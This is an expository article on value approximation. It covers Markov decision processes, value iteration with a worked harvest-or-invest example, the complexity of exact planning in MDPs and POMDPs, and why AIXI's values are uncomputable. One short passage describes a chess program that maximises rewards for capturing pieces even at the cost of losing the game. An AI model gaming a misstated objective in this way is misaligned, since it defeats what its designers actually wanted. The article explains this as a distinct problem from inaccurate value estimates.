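# Value approximation: why agents cannot compute their value functions exactly, and what follows

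## What a value function is and how it would be computed exactly

A value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect from each situation it may be in. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use value functions to study sequential decisions, in which one choice alters the choices that follow. An agent that knew its value function could compare its options and take the one with the highest value. Many models in decision theory assume an exact agent, which knows its value function without error and chooses in this way. Real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited time, memory and computation, and they work with estimates except in small or specially structured problems. Value approximation is the study of how agents form these estimates and how errors in the estimates change their choices.

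Richard Bellman developed the mathematics in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Approximation was part of it from the start. *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) used a simple decision problem to illustrate several approximation techniques. *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959) proposed using extra computing time, which was expensive, in place of extra memory, "which does not exist".

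### States, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this property as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans. Its states are two levels of battery charge, and its actions are to search, wait and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. If the agent cannot observe the state directly and must infer it from observations,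 the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one earns, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards still matter.

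The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. The action value, or Q-value, is the same expected sum when the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the policy.

Reward is what the agent receives now, and value is the total reward it can expect. The two can favour different actions, since an action that yields no reward now may lead to a better state. In decision theory, utility is a number attached to a complete outcome, and it ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. In an MDP the outcome is a whole history, and its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. This limits the preferences an MDP can represent, because someone who cares most about the worst moment in a history may rank histories in a way that no simple sum of step-by-step rewards reproduces. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* accordingly presents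 the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward as a hypothesis, the "reward hypothesis". Usage varies, and Chen and colleagues call value functions and Q-values themselves "utility functions".

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Write V(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy. The Bellman optimality equation relates this number to the values of the states that may come next. In words: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for whichever action makes that total largest. In symbols:

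V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s, a).

Because V appears on both sides, the formula is a system of equations to be solved together, with one equation and one unknown for each state. When there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The greedy policy uses that solution to choose the action that looks best one step ahead in each state. This policy is optimal because V(s′) already accounts for everything that happens later.

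The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so ordinary elimination does not solve them. Value iteration instead turns the equation into an update rule, as the textbook's chapter *Dynamic Programming* explains. It starts with any guess, such as zero for every state. Each pass over all the states, called a sweep, puts the current guess into the right-hand side, computes the left-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess.

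Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Suppose the current estimates are wrong by at most e. The expected value of the next state is an average of these estimates, so it is also wrong by at most e, and discounting reduces that to γe. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the largest error. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, derive from this that the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ).

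### An example: harvest or invest

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 has two possible states, A and B. In A it can harvest, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or invest, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B. In B it receives a reward of 2 at every step forever and has no further choices.

The exact values are easy to find by hand. B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Investing from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Harvesting forever is worth 10, and harvesting once before investing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. So the agent should invest immediately, and A is worth 18.

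Value iteration from zero takes several sweeps to reach this result. In the table, the harvesting and investing columns show the two totals that each sweep compares, and the larger becomes the new estimate for A.

| Sweep | Harvest | Invest | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
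| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 13.12 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 11.03 | 11.03 | 13.03 | 6.97 |
| Exact | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

In the first two sweeps, harvesting has a higher estimated value than investing. An agent that stopped there and acted on that comparison would harvest for ever and collect 10 instead of 18. Its policy loss, the value it gives up by not following an optimal policy, would be 8. From the third sweep on, investing has the higher estimated value, even though the estimate for A after three sweeps is 3.42 and the true value is 18.

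The right action can appear this early because a choice depends only on the difference between two totals. From the third sweep on, the estimates for A and B are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel when the two are compared. By the fourth sweep, investing leads by 0.8, which is exactly its true lead, although both values are still wrong by more than 13. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) report in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that, in practice, the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged.

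*The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives a three-state problem in which value iteration can prefer the wrong action for arbitrarily many sweeps. The agent chooses between a single payment now and a move to a state that pays 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the move is worth 9. If the single payment is 8.9996, value iteration starting from zero prefers it for roughly the first 95 sweeps, and payments closer to 9 prolong the mistake without limit. However, the agent loses only about 0.0004 by choosing the payment. A 2020 sequel, *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, shows that such difficulties disappear when a nearly optimal policy is enough. Harvest-or-invest is more worrying, because stopping early there loses almost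 half of what the agent could have had.

Value iteration never quite reaches the exact values, so it needs a stopping rule. After k sweeps, the estimate for B is 20 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is always less than 20. The rule in *Dynamic Programming* is to stop once a sweep changes the values by less than some small threshold, but the remaining error can be larger than that change. In the example, the thirtieth sweep is the first to change the values by less than 0.1, and both are then still off by 0.85. Research on better rules continues, and *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) seeks conditions that guarantee both a finite number of sweeps and a known bound on the remaining error.

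Policy iteration is an alternative that can reach the exact values. It starts from some policy, computes that policy's true values, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. With the policy fixed, there is no maximum to take, so the equations are linear. Starting from "always harvest", the agent finds that A is worth 10 and B is worth 20. Investing would then bring 18, so it switches, evaluates the new policy, and finds nothing left to improve. Here one switch gives the exact answer, but every round requires solving a full system of linear equations.

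### The curse of dimensionality

This computation is trivial with two states, and even large problems need only a modest number of sweeps. Chen and colleagues show that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most about 1/(1 − γ) × ln(initial error/ε) sweeps, however many states there are. For harvest-or-invest and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 53 sweeps, and the actual number is 51. Large problems are hard because each sweep must visit every state. If any state can lead to any other, the work per sweep grows with the square of the number of states, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note.

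The number of states grows very fast. A state is usually a combination of features: a door is open or shut, a machine works or is broken. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 10 features give 1,024 states, 30 give more than a billion, and 100 give about 10³⁰. The description of the problem may remain short all the while. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a model written in terms of features can be very compact when each action affects only a few of them. A problem that fits on one page can thus have a table of values that fits on no computer. (How much work such problems require of any method whatever is a matter for complexity theory.)

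Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality". He was thinking of quantities that vary continuously, such as wealth or temperature, which a computer has to replace with a grid of points. A grid with N points for each of d quantities has Nᵈ states. Ten variables with ten points each give 10¹⁰ states, and at eight bytes per value the table alone takes 80 gigabytes. If any state can lead to any other, a single sweep has to go through at least 10²⁰ pairs of states, which takes about 3,200 years at a billion pairs a second. Faster machines help little, because each additional variable multiplies the number of states by ten and the number of pairs by a hundred. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that the curse limits exact dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, to problems that are small or can be converted into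 smaller ones.

In general, methods cleverer than a grid face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a lower bound, proved by Chow and Tsitsiklis in 1989, that holds for every possible algorithm. With d continuous state variables, c continuous action variables and a permitted error of ε, the worst-case number of arithmetic operations grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2d + c). With five state variables and one action variable, halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Problems with helpful structure can require fewer operations than this worst-case bound.

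Even backgammon has too many states for an agent to compute its value function exactly. The rules are fully known and the board shows the whole state, but the game has about 10²⁰ states. A table storing each state's value in eight bytes would fill 800 million one-terabyte disks. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving the game's Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of its day. The chapter concludes that optimality is "an ideal that agents can only approximate".

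### Too little computation, too little data, or the wrong objective

In backgammon, the only obstacle to finding the exact value function is a lack of computing power. In other settings, an agent may also lack data or have the wrong objective, and each of these shortcomings needs a different remedy.

Suppose the agent in harvest-or-invest does not know the reward at B and has to estimate it from a few visits. If the rewards vary, and the first few happen to average 1 when the true average is 2, the agent will compute that investing is worth 9 and harvesting forever is worth 10, so it will harvest. Its arithmetic is correct, but it makes the same mistake as the agent that stopped after two sweeps. Many learning methods work this way. Chen and colleagues describe model-based methods as first estimating the transition probabilities from data and then planning as though the estimates were accurate.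 Lack of data and lack of computation can both lead an agent to compare options by values that differ from the true ones. Value approximation deals first with limited computation, and also with limited data when it causes this problem.

A wrongly stated objective is a separate problem from an inaccurate value function. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that earns rewards for taking its opponent's pieces and might find a way to take them even at the cost of losing the game. Such a program could have an exact value function, but its values would be correct for the reward its designers wrote down. More computation or data would only make it better at taking pieces.

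## How hard exact values are to compute when the model is finite

The work needed to compute exact values depends on the form of the agent's model. If the model is in the simplest form, a table of every reward and transition probability, the agent can find exact values in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary between feasible and infeasible problems. Most agents, however, have only a short description of a very large world, or cannot observe its state, and either condition can put the problem well beyond that boundary.

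### The value function as a linear program

A linear program asks for the lowest or highest total of some variables that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne showed in 1960 that an MDP fits this form, as Ye (2023) recounts in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*. In the Bellman equation, V(s) equals the largest of several totals, one for each action, so it is at least as large as every one of them. The linear program keeps only this weaker condition, which contains no maximum, and looks for the smallest numbers that meet it:

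minimise Σₛ V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

The solution is the true value function because the true values are the smallest numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. If a set of numbers satisfies them, a sweep of value iteration can only lower those numbers or leave them unchanged, and repeated sweeps converge to the true values. Each number must therefore be at least as large as the true value of its state. The true values also satisfy the inequalities, so they have the smallest possible sum.

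Harvest-or-invest has three inequalities. Harvesting gives V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(A), which simplifies to V(A) ≥ 10. Investing gives V(A) ≥ 0.9 V(B). The single action in B gives V(B) ≥ 2 + 0.9 V(B), or V(B) ≥ 20. The smallest values that satisfy all three are V(B) = 20 and V(A) = 18.

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal total. In the dual of an MDP, each variable is the discounted number of times the agent takes a particular action, added up over one start in each state. Post and Ye (2012) call this quantity flux in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*. If the agent invests immediately, the flux of the action in B is 19, of which 10 comes from the start in B and 9 from the start in A. At a reward of 2 each time, that makes 38, the sum of the two states' values, compared with 30 if the agent always harvests.

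Post and Ye show that each corner of the region of permitted fluxes corresponds to exactly one policy. The simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a region. Applied to the dual, it is a form of policy iteration that changes the action in one state at a time.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. An MDP with N states and M actions per state can be written as a linear program with N variables and NM inequalities, so MDPs are too. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first presented in 1995) describes this as the only proof then known that MDPs are solvable in polynomial time, and adds that the polynomial-time methods of the day were too slow for practical use. It also reports a result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that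 solving MDPs is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could solve MDPs very quickly, they could also quickly solve every other problem solvable in polynomial time, which researchers consider unlikely.

### Methods whose step count ignores the size of the numbers

Khachiyan's method performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, whereas the operation count of a strongly polynomial method depends only on how many numbers there are. For an MDP, that means the number of states and actions. A stricter definition also limits memory, since a few operations can produce enormous numbers. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which takes only n multiplications to compute but about 2ⁿ binary digits to store.

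The time value iteration takes to solve an MDP depends heavily on the digits of the discount factor. Each 9 added to γ = 0.99 multiplies the effective horizon by ten, and the number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion. Rewards with many digits can also slow value iteration, as in Feinberg and Huang's three-state problem.

Policy iteration looked more promising because it moves through a finite set of policies and never returns to one it has left. But a model with N states and M actions per state has Mᴺ policies, and some versions of the method visit very many of them. Littman and colleagues describe a family of problems, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, for a version that always changes the action in the lowest-numbered state where it can improve the policy. The starting policy and the optimal policy differ in a single state, yet the method goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies to get from one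 to the other, or about 280 trillion for 100 states.

The first strongly polynomial result for a fixed discount factor came from Yinyu Ye in 2005, with a specialised method. Ye later proved that ordinary policy iteration also qualifies, as does the simplex method with its classic rule for choosing the next corner. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick then tightened the bound for policy iteration. With N states and K actions in all, the number of rounds is at most proportional to

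K/(1 − γ) × ln(N/(1 − γ))

In Ye's proof, at least one non-optimal action permanently drops out of the policy after a limited number of rounds. There are at most K − N such actions, so the process must end. The bound does not depend on the rewards or probabilities, but it depends heavily on γ. For 1,000 states with ten actions each, it grows about 150-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.999.

Post and Ye removed γ from the bound for deterministic MDPs, in which every action leads to one definite next state. A policy then leads from each state along a path into a cycle, which the agent repeats forever. Flux is small on paths and large on cycles, and in each case it lies within a known range. Post and Ye use these ranges to show that the simplex method makes many small improvements on paths, followed by occasional large ones on cycles, and finishes after at most on the order of N³K² log²N changes.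 The proof does not carry over to actions with random outcomes.

Graur and colleagues found a direct way to turn approximate values into exact ones, by deleting bad actions until an optimal policy is left. Their algorithm picks a policy and computes its values exactly, which only requires solving linear equations. It then estimates the optimal values to within some error ε, using any approximate method, such as value iteration. For every action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimated value of the next state, then subtracts the estimated value of the current state. With exact values, this difference would be zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Errors can shift it by at most (1 + γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor, because the value of the current state may be off by ε and the discounted value of the next state by γε. If the difference is below −(1 + γ)ε,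 no optimal policy uses the action, and the algorithm deletes it.

Choosing ε was difficult because no known formula gave a sufficient accuracy in advance. Graur and colleagues tie ε to the loss of the policy they picked. They prove that an error smaller than (1 − γ)/(2(1 + γ)) times this loss is always enough to identify at least one bad action. In harvest-or-invest, the policy of always harvesting has a loss of 8, so estimates accurate to within 0.21 are enough to delete harvesting. Only one policy then remains, and solving linear equations gives its exact values, which value iteration only approaches.

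The loss is not known beforehand, but the algorithm can bound it from the values of the chosen policy. It also subtracts those values from the problem, so the approximate method estimates only the possible improvement. Each round either deletes at least one action or proves that the current policy is optimal. Picking the policy at random reduces the expected number of rounds from about the number of actions to about the number of states. The total running time still grows as γ approaches 1, but in the best versions it grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ).

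### The linear programming results of November 2026

Whether every linear program has a strongly polynomial algorithm was an open question, the ninth on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero...* (2024) gave one for programs in which no inequality contains more than two variables, or no variable appears in more than two inequalities. These include deterministic MDPs, since each of their inequalities links the value of one state to that of one successor. The algorithm does not cover general MDPs, because an action with several possible outcomes brings more values into its inequality.

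On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Littman and colleagues had noted that such an algorithm would yield one for MDPs. The discount factor γ is one of the linear program's input numbers, so the count of arithmetic operations no longer depends on how close γ is to 1. This answers a question that Ye listed as open in 2023.

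OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a reasonably short path of edges connects any two corners of the region that a linear program describes. Because the conjecture is false, a simplex method that only walks along edges cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the result has limited practical relevance, since real implementations use many tricks that this picture leaves out. The disproof is no obstacle for MDPs, because corners correspond to policies, as Post and Ye describe, and an agent can get from any policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time. N edges therefore always suffice, but it is hard to find a short path without knowing where it ends.

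Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, two players with opposite interests move through the same kind of table, and both see the current state. The value of a state is a maximum where one player moves and a minimum where the other does, so the step that turned an MDP into a linear program no longer works. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had a polynomial bound only for a fixed discount factor. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed algorithms for such games that run in quasipolynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Adding an opponent who sees everything therefore does not make exact values infeasible to compute, as long as the agent has the table.

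### When the table is too large to write down

The step counts for all these methods are measured in terms of the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of features. With 100 yes-or-no features, the linear program has about 10³⁰ variables.

Michael Littman proved in 1997 that no method that skips the table and works directly from the short description is efficient in every case. He studied planning problems in which features describe the states and each action has a compact description of its effects. For these problems, deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning in at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the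 length of the input. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be reduced to it, that is, efficiently translated into it. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

The planning problem belongs to EXPTIME because a computer can write out the exponentially large table and solve its linear program in exponential time. To show that the problem is also EXPTIME-hard, the proof uses the features as a computer's memory, with one feature per bit. The agent chooses some of the computer's moves, and the rest are random. If the agent must reach the goal with certainty, it needs a response to every possible random move, so these moves have the same effect as those of a hostile opponent. Games of this kind, played on a memory of limited size, can encode every problem in EXPTIME.

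The theorem depends on plans that may be extremely long, even when the problem has a short description. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 60 discs, for example, takes more than 10¹⁸ moves. When Littman restricted plans to a polynomial number of steps, the problem became PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This restricted version is often closer to the problem facing an agent that discounts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything beyond step 200 adds less than one hundred-millionth to the total, so an agent that accepts a tiny error can ignore it. The remaining problem is still PSPACE-complete in general. Even when the value function is guaranteed to have a compact formula, that formula is not always easy to find.

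### When the agent cannot see the state

Partial observation makes exact values hard to compute even when the model is small. In a POMDP, the agent has to base its choice on everything it has done and observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible observation sequences after 50 steps, and the best action may be different for each.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the problem's description. Polynomial memory suffices because a computer can work through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. They showed that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by a reduction from deciding whether logical formulas with alternating "there exists" and "for all" are true.

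Here is a small case. Two variables, x and y, can each be true or false, and there are two clauses: "x or y" and "not x or not y". Both clauses hold only if exactly one of the variables is true. The question is whether there exists an x such that, for all y, both clauses hold. The reduction turns this question into a decision problem as follows:

1. Chance picks one of the two clauses and hides its choice from the agent.
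2. The agent sets x.
3. Chance sets y by tossing a coin, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent receives 1 if the hidden clause holds and 0 otherwise.

The agent can be certain of its reward only if its choice of x satisfies both clauses for both values of y. No choice does, and its best expected reward is 3/4. If the coin toss came before the agent's move, the agent could set x to the opposite of y and always receive 1. The formula with this order is also true, since for all y there exists a suitable x. In general, the agent chooses the variables that follow "there exists", coin tosses set those that follow "for all", and the formula is true exactly when the best policy has a value of 1.

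The POMDP stays small because its state needs to record only the hidden clause, the variable whose turn it is, the latest coin toss, and whether the clause already holds. For 50 variables and 200 clauses, a few tens of thousands of states are enough. The problem is hard only because the clause is hidden. If the agent could see it, the problem would be an ordinary MDP with a small table, and in the example the agent would set x to satisfy the clause and receive 1 every time.

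Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer every question about exact values, however much time it has. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether some policy for a POMDP has a value above a given threshold. They started from an earlier result about machines that read a string of symbols and move at random among finitely many states. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing is in the same position as someone choosing the string, with its actions as the symbols. (The model here is still finite; the universal agent AIXI, which considers every computable environment, raises further problems.)

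The theorem also holds with discounting, but the agent can then approximate the optimal value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it can find that value to within 0.1 by looking 44 steps ahead. Looking further ahead gives a more accurate answer, but if the value equals the threshold exactly, no finite number of steps will establish that. With two actions and two observations per step, looking 44 steps ahead means considering about 3 × 10²⁶ histories. Without discounting, even approximating the optimal value is undecidable.

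Efficient methods cannot always find even a rough estimate. Suppose the agent now plays 1,000 rounds, and in each one it sets all the variables of the same 200-clause formula without seeing a newly, randomly drawn clause. It receives 1 at the end only if it satisfied the hidden clause in every round, and it learns nothing useful during play. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can use it every time, and the value is 1. If no assignment does, the agent fails each round with a probability of at least 1 in 200, so the value is at most 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 0.007. A method that could estimate values to within a factor of ten would distinguish these cases and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this standard problem.

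In 2001, Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved that, for several types of POMDP, polynomial-time methods cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Some of their theorems are unconditional, and others assume that certain complexity classes differ.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given group is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying all groups. If P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equalled NP, computers could find such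 solutions efficiently.

Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXPTIME. Mathematicians have known since 1965 that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, so P and EXPTIME differ. At least one of the last three classes must therefore contain problems that the class before it does not, but nobody has proved which.

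| Problem | Difficulty | Polynomial-time method for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP given as a table | P-complete | Yes |
| MDP described by features, plans of any length | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| MDP described by features, polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | No, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| POMDP given as a table, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | No, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| The same POMDP, value to within a factor of ten | At least as hard as any problem in NP | No, if P ≠ NP |
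| POMDP given as a table, infinite horizon, exact threshold | Undecidable | No, and no slower method either |

P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because it follows from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP. A proof that P = NP would therefore not be enough to show that finite-horizon POMDPs can be solved in polynomial time.

As of 3 December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, since it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. In November, Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications. This result does not settle P versus NP, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have considered a "warmup"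 since the late 1970s.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, also turned out to be false. Researchers had often relied on it to show that a problem takes exponential time, and not merely more than polynomial time. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not make P equal to NP. Estimates of planning time that rest on the hypothesis are no longer supported, but none of the entries in the table depends on it.

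These hardness results all concern the worst case. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about, and the same is true of EXPTIME-completeness. Some problems with 100 features are too hard for any method, but others split into 100 separate two-state problems, which an agent can solve exactly and quickly.

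## Why a universal agent's values cannot be computed

An agent that starts without a model of its world must learn how that world works while it estimates values. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized mathematical model of such an agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the theory built around AIXI as today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. No computer can run AIXI, however much time it has. Whether a computer can approach it depends on how one defines value and whether the agent may accept a small loss.

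### How AIXI weighs environments

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment is a program that turns the history of actions and percepts into probabilities for the next percept. It may depend on the whole history and never return to the same situation, so MDPs and POMDPs are special cases.

The starting weight of an environment is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each weight by the probability its environment gave that percept. Suppose the shorter program gives every percept a probability of 1/2, and the longer one predicts every percept correctly with certainty. The two weights are equal after ten percepts, and after twenty the longer program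 has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one.

AIXI follows the optimal policy for the mixture, which is the weighted average of all the environments. It is therefore optimal relative to its starting weights, but it may do poorly in the environment it faces.

### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI learns by a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which is itself impossible to compute. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the difficulty to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any program that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, one can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can eventually succeed on every computable sequence.

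*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the argument to actions. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment can run this program and give a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the program predicts, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive starting weight w.

By assumption, AIXI never departs from the program, so it receives only zeros and learns to expect more of them. The value it assigns to following the program therefore approaches 0. But the trap environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below w. Departing has the highest possible value in that environment, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI always estimates the value of departing to be at least w. Once its estimate for following the program falls below w,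 AIXI must depart, which contradicts the assumption.

### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how far they are from being computable. Its lowest level, Δ⁰₁, contains the computable problems. For these, a program stops with the answer or, if the answer is a real number, with an approximation as precise as the user requested.

The next level, Δ⁰₂, contains the limit-computable problems. For these, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nothing indicates when the guesses are close. One example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A computer can run the program, guess "no" while it runs, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but as long as it is "no", it might still change.

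At Δ⁰₃, an ordinary computer cannot even produce guesses that converge to the right value. To do that, it would need an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Δ⁰₄ requires a stronger oracle that also does this for programs that use the first oracle.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent can guide practical research only if it is limit computable. The table gives the levels within which they place several agents. The standard and recursive definitions of value differ only for environments that may stop producing percepts.

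| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, standard value, endless future | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| AIXI, standard value, fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI, recursive value, endless future | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never stops | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |

These are upper bounds, and the lower bounds are less complete. Exact AIXI is never computable. Other lower bounds depend on the universal machine, which is roughly the programming language AIXI uses to measure program length. With the standard definition and an endless future, Leike and Hutter construct universal machines for which even an ε-optimal AIXI, which may fall short of the best value by a small amount ε, is not limit computable. With the recursive definition, they show that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine, but they do not settle whether exact AIXI is.

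### Why ties are hard to detect

In every row of the table, accepting a small loss lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to detect ties. Suppose an agent can compute the values of two actions to any precision. It estimates both at 0.50, with an error of at most 0.01, so either action could be better. It reduces the error to 0.0001, and the ranges of possible values still overlap. The ranges will eventually separate if the values differ, and the agent can then choose, but they will overlap at every precision if the values are equal. The agent can never distinguish a tie from a difference smaller than its current error.

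No algorithm can always stop comparing two actions and pick a best one, even though either would be fine in a tie. Take any computer program, and let action A give a reward of 2⁻ⁿ if the program stops after n steps with output 0, and action B give a reward of 2⁻ⁿ if it stops after n steps with output 1. Otherwise an action gives no reward, so the two tie if the program never stops. Both values are computable, and running the program for 20 steps gives them to within a millionth.

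Suppose some algorithm always chose a best action. A programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to the choice that the program itself defines. The program outputs 1 if the algorithm chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. Either way, the algorithm has chosen the action that earns no reward, so no such algorithm exists. The loss is tiny, however, because the program must run longer than the algorithm. An agent willing to lose 0.001 can run the program for ten steps and choose either action if it hasn't stopped by then.

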